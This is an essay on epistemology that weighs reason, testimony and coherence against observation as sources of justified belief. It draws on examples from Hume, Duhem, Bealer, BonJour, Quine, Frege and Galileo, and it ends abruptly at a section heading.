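# Reason, Testimony and Coherence as Sources of Justified Belief, Compared with Observation

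## What counts as observation, evidence and justification

One of the oldest questions in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief, is where justified beliefs come from. People support some beliefs by looking, listening and measuring, and others by reasoning, by taking somebody's word, or by noticing how well a set of beliefs fits together. Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning, testimony and coherence can support a belief by themselves, and about how strong that support is compared with observation.

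In *Justifying Beliefs Acquired through Testimony*, Chen starts from Chen's own date of birth, 17 July 1991, as the sort of belief nobody would normally doubt. Chen was present at the birth, but a newborn cannot learn the date. The belief must have come from somewhere else, and of the two likely sources, official documents and the word of Chen's parents, Chen finds only the second reasonable. On that account, Chen observed only somebody talking. Similarly, most people who can give the Moon's average distance, about 384,000 kilometres, have seen only a bright disc in the sky, and a disc that size could be a small object nearby or a large one far away.

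People also learn about history, politics and science mostly through testimony, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Even David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher whom later empiricists count as one of their own, thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes Hume's remark and adds that almost everyone agrees that people learn from one another, and that most of the dispute is over how and when they do.

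### Justification and defeat

Justification, or warrant, is what makes it reasonable to hold a belief as true. A person can have excellent grounds for a false belief, and a lucky guess can be true without any justification. Justification is *empirical* (the older term is *a posteriori*) when it comes from sense experience or instrument records. It is *a priori* when it does not rely on experience as evidence, though a person may need experience to learn the concepts.

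The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* illustrates the contrast between a priori and empirical justification with fifteen groups of sentences. Thinking is enough to establish that 2 + 2 = 4, but not that two quarts of one liquid added to two quarts of another make four quarts. Water and carbon tetrachloride, for example, do not. Someone who had only mixed water with water would still have had good empirical grounds for expecting four quarts.

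In this report, observation includes readings from instruments. Philosophers differ over how broadly to apply the term. Bas van Fraassen counted the moons of Jupiter as observable, because an astronaut could see them from close up, but he excluded microscopic things. Dudley Shapere was willing to call the detection of neutrinos from inside the Sun direct observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives both examples, along with a thought experiment by Paul Feyerabend that makes the boundary look unimportant. Feyerabend argued that if equipment registered the magnitude of some quantity, scientists could test a theory against its output just as well as against records of what people perceived. What matters is whether the reading or perception varies with the thing in question.

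A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief had. In an example from *Epistemic Defeaters*, somebody reasonably believes that a bowl contains sugar, until they add some to their coffee and it tastes of salt. The salty taste is evidence against the belief itself. Other defeaters weaken only the grounds for a belief. For example, a widget looks blue, but then its owner mentions that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may still be blue, but its appearance no longer gives much reason to think so.

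Some philosophers use "defeater" more widely, to include facts the believer has never heard of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* discusses Alvin Goldman's case of Henry, who drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. Many philosophers deny that Henry *knows* it is a barn. His belief is nonetheless reasonable until somebody mentions the fakes, which gives him a defeater in the sense that matters for justification.

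A priori beliefs can have defeaters as well. In a case John Hawthorne describes, someone works carefully through a proof, and experts then tell them it is probably mistaken. That person should lose confidence, even if the experts are wrong and the proof is correct. This counts against Hilary Putnam's view that a priori truths, if there are any, are truths that it is always rational to believe. "A priori" describes the kind of support a belief has, and that support can be weak or misleading.

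### Experience that enables and experience that is evidence

Following a written proof or taking a friend's word requires the senses, so if any use of the senses made a belief empirical, there would be nothing left to compare with observation. The usual answer is to distinguish experience that enables a belief from experience that is evidence for it. Experience *enables* a belief when it supplies the concepts or brings the claim to mind. It is *evidence* when it is part of what makes the belief reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* takes a narrow view of enabling experience, on which an a priori claim may require only the experience of learning the language that expresses it.

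Tyler Burge applied this distinction to testimony. He argued that hearing the words only enables the hearer to understand a message, and that the warrant for believing it comes from that understanding, together with a presumption that the source is rational. Much of what people learn from one another could therefore be warranted a priori, even facts about stop signs and train times.

Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, test whether an experience is part of someone's evidence by asking what support would remain if it turned out to be a hallucination. A student who grasps a proof of the Pythagorean theorem with the help of a diagram, then learns that the diagram was a hallucination, still has as much support for the theorem as before. But if Ben believes there is a stop sign on the corner because Mary said so, then learns that he hallucinated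 Mary, he has no support left for his belief. Hearing Mary was therefore part of his evidence. Christensen and Kornblith also compare Ben's learning the time from Mary with his learning it from a clock. In both cases he perceives something that represents the time by convention, and he makes no conscious inference. It is hard to see why the clock should give him empirical support and Mary some other kind.

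The test is a good one, but it causes trouble for long proofs. Williamson (2024), in *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?*, describes a mathematician who writes down a long argument late at night and checks it line by line the next morning. If she learned that she had been hallucinating half the time, she could not claim that she still had a valid proof. She might redo any single step in her head, but she cannot hold the whole proof there. Checking a step is also partly a perceptual skill, because she has to recognise that a passage has the form "if A then C; A; therefore C", much as a chess master recognises a position on the board. Williamson concludes that the distinction between a priori and empirical can be drawn but is not a deep one.

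That may go further than the example requires. The two labels could instead apply to particular people's grounds for a belief, and sometimes only to parts of those grounds. Three students might believe the same theorem, one from a short argument done in the head, another from forty pages of notes, and the third because a professor said it was true. Experience plays a different part in supporting each student's belief.

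### How much a piece of evidence should move a belief

Justification comes in degrees, and probability is the standard way to put numbers on them, from 0 for a claim that is certainly false to 1 for one that is certainly true. Odds carry the same information in another form: a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Call the odds before the evidence arrives the *prior odds* and the odds afterwards the *posterior odds*. Bayes' rule, named after the English minister Thomas Bayes, connects them:

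$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The left side gives the posterior odds on a claim *H* given evidence *E*. The first term on the right is the prior odds, and the last is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Anything with a ratio above 1 is evidence for the claim, and anything below 1 is evidence against it.

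Suppose a medical test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. If one person in ten has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 9 raises them to 9 to 9, or even. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 1,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, while 900 are healthy and 90 of them also test positive. So a positive result from a test that is right nine times in ten leaves the patient with a 50% chance of being ill. A negative result has a ratio of 10/90 and lowers the odds to 1 to 81.

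A second positive result would raise even odds to 9 to 1, provided the two tests' errors are independent. If the laboratory only rereads the same contaminated sample, the second result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and adds almost nothing. Defeaters like the blue light work similarly. A patient who learns that somebody mixed up the samples should disregard the positive result and return to odds of 1 to 9.

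The rule does not require *E* to be an observation of the thing itself. A friend's remark or a newspaper report also has a likelihood ratio, so the rule can be used to compare very different sources. It does not supply the prior odds, and two people whose prior odds are far apart can see the same result and still disagree.

### Why observation alone settles little

Bread has nourished people so far, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume argued in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter first published in 1748, that no reasoning supports this step, which is now known as the problem of induction. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument as a dilemma. The inference from past loaves to the next one presupposes the uniformity principle, which says that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Any argument for this principle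 must come from either pure reasoning or experience. Pure reasoning can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny, and nature could change course without contradiction. Hume imagined something falling from the clouds that was like snow except that it tasted of salt or felt like fire. Arguments from experience all presuppose that the future will resemble the past, so using one to support the principle would be circular.

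Hume wrote that only "a fool or madman" would reject experience as a guide, and he thought custom leads us to expect that bread will go on nourishing us. Bayes' rule shows why observing past loaves is not enough to justify that expectation. Compare the hypothesis that bread always nourishes with the hypothesis that it nourishes until midnight tonight and poisons people afterwards. Both predict that every loaf eaten so far would nourish, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, however many loaves there have been. Everyone rightly ignores the second hypothesis, but only because its prior odds are so low.

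Some of the replies in Henderson's survey use reasoning to fill the gap. Kant held that the mind can know a priori that events have causes, because experience would be impossible otherwise. David Armstrong and Laurence BonJour argued that it is rational, without further evidence, to infer the best explanation of a regularity. If any of these replies works, observation needs help from a priori justification before it can support any prediction. Other philosophers deny that an inference needs a supporting argument to be justified. On their view, observation can support predictions without that help, but anyone who wants to treat observation as special must then explain why people may trust induction without an argument but not testimony.

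The other difficulty arises before any prediction. A doctor cannot use a number in a notebook without knowing that it is a thermometer reading, and the reading is no use if thermometers of that sort do not track a patient's temperature. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that without theory it is impossible to adjust an instrument or interpret what it shows. He concluded that a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. For example, Newton's theory that light consists of projectiles was used to predict that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. The prediction also relied on other assumptions, including some about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, so the false assumption could be one of those instead of the projectile theory itself.

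In another of Duhem's examples, Otto Wiener looked for interference bands that should have appeared if Franz Neumann was right about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. He found none and rejected Neumann's hypothesis. Henri Poincaré then showed that one could keep the hypothesis by giving up the assumption that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light.

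Experiments can still settle some questions. Suppose a physicist is 50% confident of a new hypothesis and 95% confident of the background theory, and treats the two as independent. If an experiment then shows only that they are not both true, confidence in the hypothesis should fall to about 5%, but confidence in the background theory only to about 90%. The result counts mostly against the claim that was already less certain. But this calculation depends on the initial 95% confidence in the background theory, which a single experiment does not provide.

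Norwood Hanson made a bolder claim in 1958, that seeing itself is "theory laden", so that a person's theories affect the act of observing and not only its interpretation. But theories don't always change what people see. In a familiar illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them, as Silins notes in *Theory Dependence and Observation*. Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, attacked the general argument that because perception shades into thought, no observation can be neutral between theories. These objections don't affect Duhem's point, which is about what a reading means and would hold even if everyone saw the dial in exactly the same way. His point is also less alarming than it can sound, because relying on a background theory does no harm if the theory is true.

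### The empiricist position and the two claims against it

Most people who use a thermometer have never tested the theory behind it; they have taken it from teachers and manufacturers. If this is an objection to empiricism, the view that gives experience first place, because it shows that observation already depends on other sources, empiricists can reply that testimony passes on what other people observed. Somebody tested thermometers, just as somebody in the delivery room looked at the calendar to record a date of birth.

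John Norton (2022), in *The Early Empiricist Tradition*, distinguishes two theses that are often held together. One is that experience is the only way to learn facts about the world that could have been otherwise. The other is that the content of experience is all that anyone can know of such facts. Norton defends the first and rejects the second, which would rule out knowledge of anything beyond what people have experienced. At its best, classical empiricism therefore holds that thought can work out what follows from what a person already accepts, but only experience can show which of the many conceivable worlds is the actual one. Hume's remarks on geometry supply the argument. Euclid's theorems would remain certain even if nature contained no circle or triangle, so they cannot show whether it contains any.

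Empiricists disagree about the role of reason in justification. Bonjour (2005), in *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on*, distinguishes moderate empiricists, who accept a priori justification but limit it to matters of definition and meaning, from radical empiricists, who follow W. V. Quine in denying that there is any.

Their opponents make two claims. The weak claim is that reason, testimony or coherence gives some beliefs support that does not derive from observation. The strong claim is that these sources can support a belief as strongly as observation does. Moderate empiricists already grant the weak claim for definitions, so they dispute it only for other beliefs. The strong claim concerns the amount of support, so evidence can bear on it even while the origin of the support is in dispute. For example, someone may think that a careful witness's testimony supports a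 belief as strongly as seeing for oneself, and also think that it does so only because witnesses have been checked in the past. Any comparison of the strength of these sources must also use observation's actual error rate, which is not zero.

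## Reason: intuition, inference and thought experiments

If Ann or Bob took the key, then it can't be that neither of them took it. Nobody needs to look for the key to accept this. Once a reader understands the sentence, it seems true, and seems as if it had to be true. Philosophers call this kind of seeming an *intuition*. Many accounts of how reason justifies belief start from the idea that when a proposition seems true to someone who understands it, this gives them some reason to believe it.

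In *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (Bealer and Strawson, 1992), George Bealer distinguishes intuition from other states that are also called intuitions. A hunch that a coin is in someone's left hand disappears when the hand opens and is empty, but an intuition can persist after it is refuted, much as the arrowhead illusion persists after measurement. Most people remember or work out that 5³ is 125 rather than intuiting it. Everyone expects a house to fall if somebody digs away the ground beneath it, but it doesn't seem that the house *must* fall, so Bealer doesn't count that expectation as a priori.

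Philosophers often rely on intuitions about cases. One such intuition is that Henry, in the town full of fake barns, doesn't know that he is looking at a barn. Bealer uses a version with one real sheep hidden among thousands of poodles that look like sheep. Intuitions about such cases are the evidence against the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and no observation of barns or sheep could replace them.

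Inference carries support from beliefs a person already holds to new ones. Suppose a concertgoer reads that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall, and then sees from a calendar that today is the 20th. The conclusion that Argerich is playing there follows by *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Paul Boghossian uses this example in *Blind Reasoning*, by Boghossian and Williamson, to ask when an inference passes justification on. The premises must be justified, and their justification must not depend on the conclusion. The inference must also be valid, meaning that true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, but validity isn't enough. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, nobody was entitled to go straight from "x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2" to "xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ", even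 though the inference was valid.

Uncertainty about the premises can also accumulate in a valid inference. The probability that the conclusion is false can be as high as the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If ten premises are each 99% probable, the conclusion is guaranteed only to be at least 90% probable, and with a hundred such premises its probability could be as low as zero. This is one reason long proofs need separate treatment.

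### Whether observation needs help from reason

Laurence BonJour's main argument for a priori justification starts from premises that empiricists accept. In his own summary, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, experience directly gives people reasons for some claims, and people also have good reasons for many claims that go beyond it, about the distant past, the future, unobservable things and laws of nature. BonJour holds that someone who sees a barometer fall and expects rain needs a good reason to accept that if the barometer falls, rain is likely. Past storms can't supply that reason by themselves, as Hume argued, and nobody directly experiences the link between past storms and today's weather. BonJour concludes that the reason can only be a priori.

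Casullo (2000), in *The Coherence of Empiricism*, turns the same argument against rationalism. Some beliefs rest directly on rational insight, and others go beyond it. Justifying the others requires a principle that itself goes beyond insight, so insight can't supply it and it must be empirical. Rationalists would reject this conclusion and could reply that a second insight supplies the principle, but an empiricist can then say that a second experience does the same for observation. To block that response, BonJour has to claim that people experience only particular red things but can grasp redness itself in thought. He explains this by saying that the property is somehow part of the thought, even though a thought about triangles isn't triangular. Casullo replies that this explains, at most, how somebody can think about particular triangular things.

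Casullo's reversal is effective against the claim that rationalism has the advantage, but it doesn't show that experience can justify a general principle, so Hume's problem remains for everyone. A bigger gap in BonJour's argument seems to be its demand for a reason behind every step. Lewis Carroll described the problem with this demand in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. If nobody may draw a conclusion without first accepting, as an extra premise, that it follows, then nobody may use that premise without accepting another, and nobody can ever draw the conclusion. People must therefore be able to follow some rules without having a reason for them. If rules of inductive inference are among these, BonJour's argument fails.

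Bealer's first argument is about the starting points of radical empiricism, the view that only experience is evidence. Radical empiricists first have to decide what counts as an experience, a theory or a simple explanation, and Bealer says they do this by intuition. If those intuitions are unreliable, so is everything built on them, and more observations won't correct a mistake about what an observation is. If they are reliable, then whatever makes them so should also make intuitions about evidence reliable, and people have plenty of intuitions that intuitions are evidence. The weak point is the inference from the first kind of intuition to the second. Someone can reliably tell observation from memory, because they have learned how people use the words, and still be wrong about which sources deserve trust. Moderate empiricists can also accept intuitions about what words mean without abandoning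 their view.

The next argument concerns epistemic norms, the standards people ordinarily use to judge beliefs. Bealer compares radical empiricism with "visualism", an imaginary doctrine that only sight provides evidence. These standards allow people to reject a source of evidence. They rejected tea leaves because the readings disagree with one another, other readers don't back them up, and events don't confirm them. Intuitions, by contrast, mostly agree, within one person and between people, and experience hardly ever contradicts them.

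But one reason experience hardly ever contradicts intuitions is that, as Bealer grants, the two are mostly about different things. Bealer himself imagines a political authority who is careful to make only consistent and untestable pronouncements. This authority passes all the checks that tea leaves fail. To exclude the authority but keep intuition, Bealer appeals to the intuition that pronouncements are a less basic source than the senses, whereas intuition is just as basic. Because this reply relies on intuition, it gives an empiricist who already doubted intuition no reason to stop.

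His remaining argument, about terms of appraisal, is against W. V. Quine's radical empiricism. Bealer reduces Quine's position to three principles: only experience is evidence, the justified theory is the simplest one that explains the evidence, and natural science is that theory. The words "justified", "simplest" and "evidence" don't occur in the laws of physics, and Quine's methods don't allow definitions that would introduce them. So the three principles aren't part of natural science, and by their own standard nobody is justified in believing them. An empiricist could introduce scientific substitutes for the missing words, but would need a definition to show that the substitutes are about justification.

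This is a strong objection to Quine's combination of views, but a much weaker one to an empiricist who allows definitions, or who, like Norton, requires experience only for facts that could have been otherwise. Bealer's arguments therefore support the weak claim that some justification doesn't come from observation, against opponents who reject even the a priori justification of logic and definitions.

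### Revision, reliability and circularity

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine wrote that "no statement is immune to revision". He extended Duhem's point about failed predictions to every belief, including the laws of logic, so that people could in principle keep any belief by changing others. His example was the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. Some physicists and logicians had proposed dropping it to simplify quantum mechanics, and Quine saw no difference in principle between that and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

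Quine later sounded less radical. He wrote in 1970 that someone who tries to deny the law of non-contradiction only changes the subject, and in 1991 he called his early statement of holism "needlessly strong". Verhaegh, in *Quine’s ‘Needlessly Strong’ Holism*, argues that Quine had changed his emphasis, not his mind. On that reading, Quine meant only that logic permits people to drop any of the beliefs involved, even when doing so would be unreasonable.

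BonJour answers in *A Rationalist Manifesto* (1992) that a failed prediction gives us reason to revise a set of beliefs only if logic makes them conflict. If the logical laws are just more beliefs in the set, anyone can remove the conflict by dropping the law that creates it, and no other belief ever has to change. Casullo points out that rationalists have a similar problem once they admit that insights are fallible, since the standards for correcting insights also rest on insight. In any case, Quine's slogan rules out a priori certainty but not a priori justification. BonJour himself accepts that experience can override an a priori reason.

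Another objection is that, even if people have intuitions, it is unclear why anyone should expect them to be right. People can see a cup reliably partly because light from it reaches their eyes, but numbers and sets, if they exist independently of people, have no effects at all. Paul Benacerraf raised this difficulty for mathematics in 1973, and Hartry Field later restated it as a demand for an explanation. Baras (2020) sets out the argument as follows in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable*. Realists about mathematics believe that mathematical facts are independent of minds and that mathematicians' beliefs mostly match them. If realists can't explain this striking match, they have a strong reason to give up realism. Other philosophers have extended the argument to morality and logic.

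In *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, Clarke-Doane separates two questions: what justifies belief in the axioms of mathematics, and why it is no coincidence that those beliefs are true. Intuition may answer the first without answering the second. The second is hard even to state. We can ask what a thermometer would have read had the room been colder, but nobody can make much sense of asking what people would have believed had 2 + 2 not been 4. In *What is the Benacerraf Problem?* (2012), Clarke-Doane concludes that no intelligible problem meets all the conditions that philosophers have placed on this problem, though *The reality of Field's epistemological challenge to platonism* (2018) replies that this misreads Field.

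If the challenge works, it is a defeater like the blue light on the widget, because it weakens the grounds for believing the theorems without giving evidence that they are false. It probably weakens the grounds for some mathematical beliefs more than others. An animal that loses count of the predators behind a bush is more likely to be killed, which partly explains why people are good at small sums, but no similar survival advantage explains why they would be right about very large infinite sets.

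Attempts to justify logic itself face a charge of circularity. Suppose someone wants to justify modus ponens from the meaning of "if". On the simplest account, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so if "p" and "if p then q" are both true, then q is true. But applying this to a particular case, to conclude that q is true, is itself a use of modus ponens. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, accepts that this is circular and points out that Quine is no better off. On Quine's account, people should adopt whichever logic, together with the rest of their theory, best predicts what they observe. Identifying that logic also takes basic logic, because somebody has to reason that the best package is the one with a certain feature, that this package has it, and that this package is therefore the best. A ban on this kind of circle would leave nobody with any justification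 for logic, a priori or empirical. That conclusion would undermine itself, because it can only be reached by using logic.

Allowing every such circle would be just as bad. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Together, these rules let us infer "the Moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white". Someone who already reasons with "tonk" could use its own rules to justify it, much as other people justify modus ponens.

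Boghossian proposes that having certain concepts requires being disposed to follow certain rules. Anyone who has the concept *if*, for example, must be disposed to reason by modus ponens, so they can't be at fault for doing so without having justified it first. He calls such reasoning "blind but blameless". In *Blind Reasoning* he admits that this account doesn't work for every concept. A racial slur may carry a rule for inferring that the people it refers to are cruel, but learning the slur doesn't entitle anyone to that conclusion. He therefore excludes concepts that require accepting some substantive belief about the world.

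Williamson replies in the same publication that people can understand a word while rejecting the rules that supposedly define it. The logician Vann McGee argued in 1985 that modus ponens sometimes fails. Before the 1980 American presidential election, it was true that if a Republican won, then if Ronald Reagan didn't win, John Anderson would. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win. But it wasn't reasonable to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Jimmy Carter was running second and Anderson was far behind. Most philosophers blame something other than modus ponens, but McGee plainly understands "if". Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, also deny that facts about meaning can be the fundamental source of the justification.

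No argument of this sort will persuade someone who doubts modus ponens. According to *Knowledge of Validity*, defenders of such arguments don't expect them to. They want to show how people who already use a rule can become justified in believing that it is valid. That seems about as much justification as anyone can have, and observation has the same limit, since people check their eyesight by looking.

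### Three cases in which intuition went wrong

Casullo suggests that rationalists stop attacking empiricism and collect evidence that insight is reliable. Rationalists accept both reason and experience as sources of justification, so they can check one against the other, and empiricists could hardly object to this method. He adds that the evidence must include apparent insights that were later discredited, as well as the usual examples from simple arithmetic.

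The most famous discredited case belongs to Gottlob Frege, the German logician who tried to derive arithmetic from logic alone. His Basic Law V says that two concepts pick out the same collection exactly when the same things fall under both:

$$\{x : F(x)\} = \{x : G(x)\} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \text{for every } x,\ F(x) \text{ holds just if } G(x) \text{ does}$$

For example, the even prime numbers and the positive square roots of 4 are the same collection, because each contains only 2. The law looks like little more than an explanation of the word "collection", but in Frege's system it implies that every concept has a corresponding collection. In June 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a concept that can't have one.

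1. Some collections are not members of themselves. The collection of all teacups, for instance, is not a teacup.
2. "Collection that is not a member of itself" is a concept, so there is a collection of everything that falls under it. Call it *R*.
3. Anything belongs to *R* exactly when it is a collection that doesn't belong to itself.
4. *R* is a collection, so step 3 applies to it: *R* belongs to *R* exactly when *R* does not belong to *R*.
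5. If *R* belongs to itself, then it doesn't, so it can't belong to itself. But then it meets the condition for belonging, so it does.

In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so Frege's system could prove that 1 equals 2. The second volume of his book was already at the printer, and he added an afterword admitting that Law V had never seemed as self-evident to him as his other laws. Later set theorists avoided the paradox by allowing a condition to pick out members only from an existing set.

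Bealer says that the principle behind the paradox still seems true to him, although he knows it is false. He defends intuition by arguing that intuitions about general principles deserve less weight than intuitions about particular cases, and that apparent conflicts often disappear when described more carefully. For example, there seem to be fewer odd numbers than whole numbers, yet each whole number can be paired with its own odd number, with none left over. Both claims are correct because "fewer" has two meanings. More careful description has not removed Russell's paradox. Reasoning exposed Frege's mistake, which counts in favour of reason, but no observation could have caught the mistake if reasoning hadn't.

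By contrast, observation was needed to test whether Euclid's parallel postulate holds in physical space. In its usual modern form, the postulate is that exactly one line through a point beside a straight line is parallel to it. Immanuel Kant took Euclid's geometry to be a priori knowledge of the space people live in. Mathematicians tried for some two thousand years to derive the postulate from Euclid's others, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky, in the 1820s and 1830s, worked out a geometry with many parallels through the point. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that this geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, so reason alone could not settle which one describes physical space. According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, mass curves space, which accounts for half of the bending of starlight near the Sun. In 2003 physicists published a measurement using radio signals that had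 passed close to the Sun on their way to and from the Cassini spacecraft. The curvature matched Einstein's prediction to within a few parts in 100,000.

The long search for a proof of Euclid's parallel postulate suggests that many mathematicians never found it obvious, and Bealer regards the case as controversial. He compares it with the mistaken observation that the Sun is about the same size as the Moon, which nobody treats as a reason to distrust eyesight in general. That is fair, but further intuition didn't correct people's intuitions about space. What survived as a priori knowledge was the conditional claim that if a space satisfies Euclid's postulates, the angles of its triangles add up to 180 degrees.

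Both of these are single cases, so they give no error rate, but one can be measured with a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in London in the 1960s. The participant sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and knows that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The participant must say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers.

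Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird reported in 1970 that only 4% of 128 students in four experiments of this design chose the right pair. Another 46% chose the equivalent of A and 4, and 33% chose the equivalent of A alone. In 2018 Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Johnson-Laird pooled 228 experiments and found that about a fifth of participants got the task right when the rule was abstract, and about three-fifths when it concerned what people may or must do. For example, Richard Griggs and James Cox found in 1982 that nearly three-quarters of their students in Florida correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old when testing a rule about the legal drinking age. Discussion also helps. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students working alone solved the abstract task, against 75% of small groups.

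Bealer says that experiments like Wason's don't test intuition in his sense, because psychologists never checked whether participants had a genuine intellectual seeming or were just making a quick judgement. That may be right, but it limits the defence, because someone who confidently picks the 4 may not be able to tell the difference either. Error rates also differed between inferences. In the 1970 experiments at least 90% of students turned over the A, which takes only modus ponens, but most failed to turn over the 7, which takes reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

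### Galileo's falling bodies

Aristotle taught that heavier bodies fall faster, in proportion to their weight. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo has a character refute this without an experiment. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of 8, a smaller one falls at a speed of 4, and the two are tied together. The slower stone should hold the faster one back, so the pair should fall at less than 8. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so according to Aristotle it should fall at more than 8. Since it can't do both, Galileo concludes that large and small bodies of the same material fall at the same speed.

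The contradiction refutes Aristotle's rule, provided that the slower stone does hold back the faster one. Galileo's further conclusion, that heavier and lighter bodies fall at the same speed, also needs the assumption that speed depends only on weight. Let *v*(*W*) be the speed of a body of weight *W*, and tie together two stones that each weigh *W*. They fall side by side and neither pulls on the other, so *v*(2*W*) = *v*(*W*). Now add a third stone of the same weight. The speed of all three must lie between *v*(2*W*) and *v*(*W*), which are equal, so *v*(3*W*) = *v*(*W*) as well. The same argument applies to each stone added, so all whole multiples of *W* fall at the same speed.

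In air, the assumption is false because weight alone doesn't fix a body's speed. A falling ball speeds up until air resistance balances its weight, and its final speed is then roughly proportional to the square root of its weight divided by its cross-section. If one ball is twice as wide as another of the same material, it has eight times the weight and four times the cross-section, so its final speed is √2, or about 1.41, times the small ball's. Joined side by side, the two have nine times the small ball's weight and five times its cross-section, so they fall at √1.8, or about 1.34, times its speed. The pair is heavier than the large ball but falls more slowly. Aristotle's claim that the heavier ball falls faster is therefore consistent with Galileo's that the small one holds it back, and both are right here. The premise about holding back can also fail, since two paper coffee filters, one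 inside the other, fall faster than either does alone.

The philosopher James Robert Brown has argued since the 1980s that Galileo's thought experiment gives a priori knowledge of nature. Galileo had no new data, and his conclusion is not a truth of logic, since a body's falling speed might have depended on something else, such as its colour. Brown holds that the mind can sometimes grasp a law of nature directly, as some philosophers think mathematicians grasp facts about numbers, though he allows that it can get things wrong.

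John Norton replies that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument with some picturesque details, here the stones and the string. To decide whether to believe its conclusion, one should write out the premises and ask what supports them. In *small-e empiricism* (2026), he says that a deep commitment to empiricism drove his critiques of thought experiments, and that Brown was the first to remark on the empiricism in those critiques.

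A parallel case supports Norton. If two charged bodies of equal mass are in the same electric field, in a vacuum, and one has twice the charge of the other, it accelerates twice as fast. When they are joined, the pair accelerates at a rate in between, even though it has more charge than either. Galileo's reasoning would show here that acceleration can't rise with charge alone. But it would be wrong to go on to conclude that all charged bodies accelerate alike, as Galileo did for falling stones. Gravity is different because it pulls on a body in proportion to its resistance to acceleration, and thought alone doesn't reveal that. Newton tested this proportionality to about one part in a thousand, using pendulums filled with gold, lead, sand, wheat and other materials. The MICROSCOPE satellite, whose final results appeared in 2022, compared titanium with platinum and found no difference in acceleration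 down to a few parts in 10¹⁵.

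## Mathematical proofs checked by people

A reader can hold all of Galileo's argument about the tied stones in mind at once, but few proofs in research mathematics are short enough for that. In 1983 mathematicians announced that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. One part was still missing until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in more than 1,200 pages. The whole proof fills hundreds of articles, and no referee ever read all of it, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs. Fukui is a psychiatrist and writes as an outsider to mathematics.

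### Derivations and ordinary proofs

A *formal derivation* is a list of formulas in an artificial language. Each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of a fixed set of rules, such as modus ponens. Whether a formula follows depends only on the arrangement of the symbols, so a person can check a derivation without knowing what it is about. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, the last formula is true.

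Mathematicians seldom write derivations. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, goes roughly as follows. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The result's prime factors are therefore not on the list, so no finite list contains every prime. A derivation would also have to define division and prove, line by line, that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Readers of the short version fill in these details themselves because they understand what the words mean.

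Philosophers disagree about whether the proof a mathematician writes owes its certainty to a longer, formal version. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) describes a standard view, almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians, that a proof is rigorous if and only if mathematicians can routinely translate it into a formal one. *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019) explains that the philosopher Yehuda Rav disagreed. He held that a proof has a meaning that cannot be reduced to symbols, whereas a derivation is only an object in a formal system.

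*Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) agrees with Rav and adds that, for many theorems, no computer could ever check a formal version. Computers have since checked formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and other very hard results, so that prediction was too pessimistic. The paper also quotes a better objection, that a person has to translate the informal proof into symbols and no machine can check that the person read it correctly.

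The standard view is about what makes a proof correct. It doesn't explain how most readers can tell that one is, because they never see a derivation.

### Remembering the earlier steps

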